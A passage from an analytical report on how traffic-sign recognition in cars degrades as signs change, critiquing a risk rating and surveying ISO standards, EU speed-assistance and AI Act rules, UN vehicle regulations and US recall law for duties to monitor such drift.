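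However, shifts have already caused errors, as with the redesigned Swedish warning sign and the 150 km/h limit on a Czech motorway. The "Unlikely" rating for drift also looks too low beside the profile's other ratings, which are "Possible" for a fallen sign and "Likely" for a sign hidden by a tree or other object. The drift entry includes ageing, which affects every sign that stays up long enough.

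Much of the disagreement arises because the profile doesn't tie "Unlikely" to a frequency, a period or a number of cars. Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of a change that causes dangerous misreadings. If such changes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% over a car's 12-year life, and the same across 12 countries in a single year. Assessors who agree on all the facts could therefore rate the same risk Unlikely or Likely.

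The rating also depends on whether it refers to the misclassification or the accident. For misclassification, which the entry's name and description emphasise, the evidence supports at least "Possible". For accidents, there is too little evidence to support either rating, because nobody has counted how many follow from outdated sign recognition. Carlton and Eshete state that the tolerance for risk in sign recognition should be low, which is a good reason to choose the higher rating when the evidence is unclear. They also allow likelihoods to differ by country, so a carmaker could rate the risk higher in Slovakia, where a major rule change is scheduled.

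The scoring has other weaknesses. It puts new signs in a separate entry for signs that are "not registered in system", which also scores 4, so the carmaker needs no plan for either risk even if together they justify one. No entry covers a familiar sign whose legal meaning changes. The closest entry, on legal requirements, is about fines for the carmaker and scores 3. The profile also suggests averaging experts' ratings but doesn't explain how to round a score such as 4.4, which results if six of ten experts choose Unlikely and four choose Possible.

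Raising the score to 5 would not guarantee a stronger response either. Risks from third-party systems score 5, and their response is still "Watch", with a check during procurement. Watching drift would be sensible if someone measured it regularly. To do that, the carmaker needs an indicator and a person responsible for it more than it needs a higher score.

### Voluntary standards

None of the legal duties described below explicitly requires testing for drift. The international standards are more relevant to drift, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

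ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as a new sign that the model misreads. Under the standard, the manufacturer should set up a field monitoring process before release, then evaluate hazards discovered during operation and deal with those that pose an unreasonable risk. The standard doesn't prescribe a statistical test or a checking interval for sign data.

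ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, which the developer has to specify, check and maintain, and it covers monitoring after release. It therefore comes closest to requiring a test of how training data changes over time, although the developer still has to choose the test and the threshold.

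Carlton and Eshete's overview of legal requirements and standards lists a US rule on protecting occupants, a standard for sensor interfaces and a two-part standard for map data, but nothing that helps with drift. It omits ISO 21448, which was already available.

### EU duties for speed assistance

The European Commission's regulation on ISA requires the manufacturer to ensure that the system stays accurate enough to meet the approval requirements for at least 14 years after the car is made.

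The manufacturer must also offer frequent data updates, including any changes needed when the EU amends its catalogue of speed limit signs. It must update map data at least once a year. These updates are free for seven years, apart from incidental costs such as internet access or a trip to the dealer. After that, the manufacturer may charge a reasonable fee. In the example, the owner might have to pay from October 2033, although the manufacturer's duty to maintain accuracy continues for another seven years. The regulation contains no rule on how an owner's refusal to pay affects that duty.

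The duty refers only to the 90% minimum over distance, so a system that scored 98% when new could lose eight points and still comply. Like the approval test, it excludes badly faded or damaged signs. The regulation defines an applicable road sign as one in the catalogue, so a new speed limit sign is not covered until the Commission adds it. A change in a country's default speed limit is covered without such an amendment, because the system must also determine national limits.

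The duty does not specify how manufacturers should check that accuracy has lasted. Manufacturers must report how much drivers use ISA and how often they override the limits, but not how often those limits are wrong. National authorities had to pass these figures to the Commission for two years from July 2024. A rise in overrides could suggest more errors, but drivers also override correct limits.

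The regulation also bars the ISA system from continuously recording, keeping or transmitting data on specific speeding incidents beyond what it needs to function or what other EU vehicle law requires. A monitoring log can store the sign, the displayed limit and the software version, but adding the car's speed at each sign could turn it into a record of speeding.

Periodic inspections are unlikely to find drift. The regulation lets inspectors check the failure warning and, where the car's technology allows, the integrity of its software. An outdated network passes both checks, because its software is intact and the car has no fault to detect. The EU-funded CERTAIN project says current inspections are not designed for increasingly complex driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). It is developing a monitoring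 and reporting system, but calls in-use safety assessment in general "conceptual, not yet operational".

### Software updates and the EU AI Act

UN Regulation 156 governs how manufacturers update vehicle software. A manufacturer must have an approved update management system, track software versions and assess whether an update affects functions that authorities have approved. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules reduce the risk of a bad release, but they don't oblige a manufacturer to issue an update when signs change, so a carmaker could comply and still leave its sign model unchanged for 14 years.

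The EU AI Act also adds little for now. As adopted in 2024, it leaves most requirements for vehicles to type-approval law, under which authorities approve a vehicle type before sale. Its requirements for high-risk AI therefore don't apply directly to a car's sign recogniser, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules for AI safety components. The Act's requirements include risk management, accuracy and training data suited to the places where the system will operate.

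The AI Act has a separate duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but the Commission does not have to take that duty into account when it writes vehicle rules. Future vehicle rules may therefore require representative training data at approval without requiring anyone to compare that data with the roads several years later.

### UN rules on driver assistance and automated driving

Different rules apply when the vehicle does more than display a speed limit. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that help control the vehicle while the driver remains responsible. It has sections on monitoring the system's operation and on software identification. The Council of the EU listed amendments to it for possible adoption in June 2026, so manufacturers need to check the amended text.

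For fully automated vehicles, the European Union already requires a safety management system and reports of specified in-use data to the approval authorities. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving, which exclude assisted driving and therefore ISA. The version for countries that recognise each other's approvals is UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A UN official expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

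The new rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the automated driving system. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also monitor performance continuously and report on it after deployment. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

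This approach suits a problem like drift because a manufacturer can add an indicator to its safety case as soon as a country announces a new sign, whereas a test with a fixed list of signs would become outdated, as the training data does. However, two manufacturers can choose very different thresholds. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no explicit performance metrics. An auditor can ask whether a manufacturer monitors sign recognition but has no common limit for how many signs a system may misread.

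The definition of a reportable event will also matter, because if a manufacturer reports only crashes and near misses, thousands of harmless misreadings of a new sign may go unreported, even though they would give the earliest warning. Some of these details were still open shortly before the vote. In May 2026, the working group on automated driving listed in-service monitoring, safety case requirements, system updates and thresholds among its topics for further work, according to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

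The United States voted for a parallel set of the same rules under a different agreement, but that agreement doesn't oblige it to adopt them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country first follows its own process and can notify the UN if it can't incorporate the rules. So the vote alone doesn't require American manufacturers to monitor their cars for drift.

### Recalls and crash reports in the United States

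US federal law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy, a duty that ends 15 years after the first sale. The remedy can be a software update, as in Waymo's school bus recall.

It is unclear when outdated sign recognition counts as a defect. In a 1975 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation, excluding failures caused by a part's normal deterioration with age and wear. That exclusion fits outdated sign recognition poorly, because a frozen network doesn't wear out and drivers who pass new signs are using the car normally. A carmaker might still argue that a recogniser which was accurate when sold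 has aged.

Crash reporting captures only some sign recognition errors. NHTSA's standing order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that occur while automated driving or level 2 assistance is in use or shortly afterwards. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. The order doesn't cover systems that only display the speed limit, or misread signs that don't lead to a crash. These requirements may change, since Congress has directed NHTSA to report twice a year on its rulemaking for automated vehicles. The agency's *Report to Congress* is the third of these reports.

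The recall duty depends on identifying a defect, so a carmaker that looks for drift may create obligations for itself. If its audit finds seven dangerous errors among 10,000 signs, it has to investigate and may have to recall the cars. A carmaker that never runs the audit may not learn of the same errors until after a crash.
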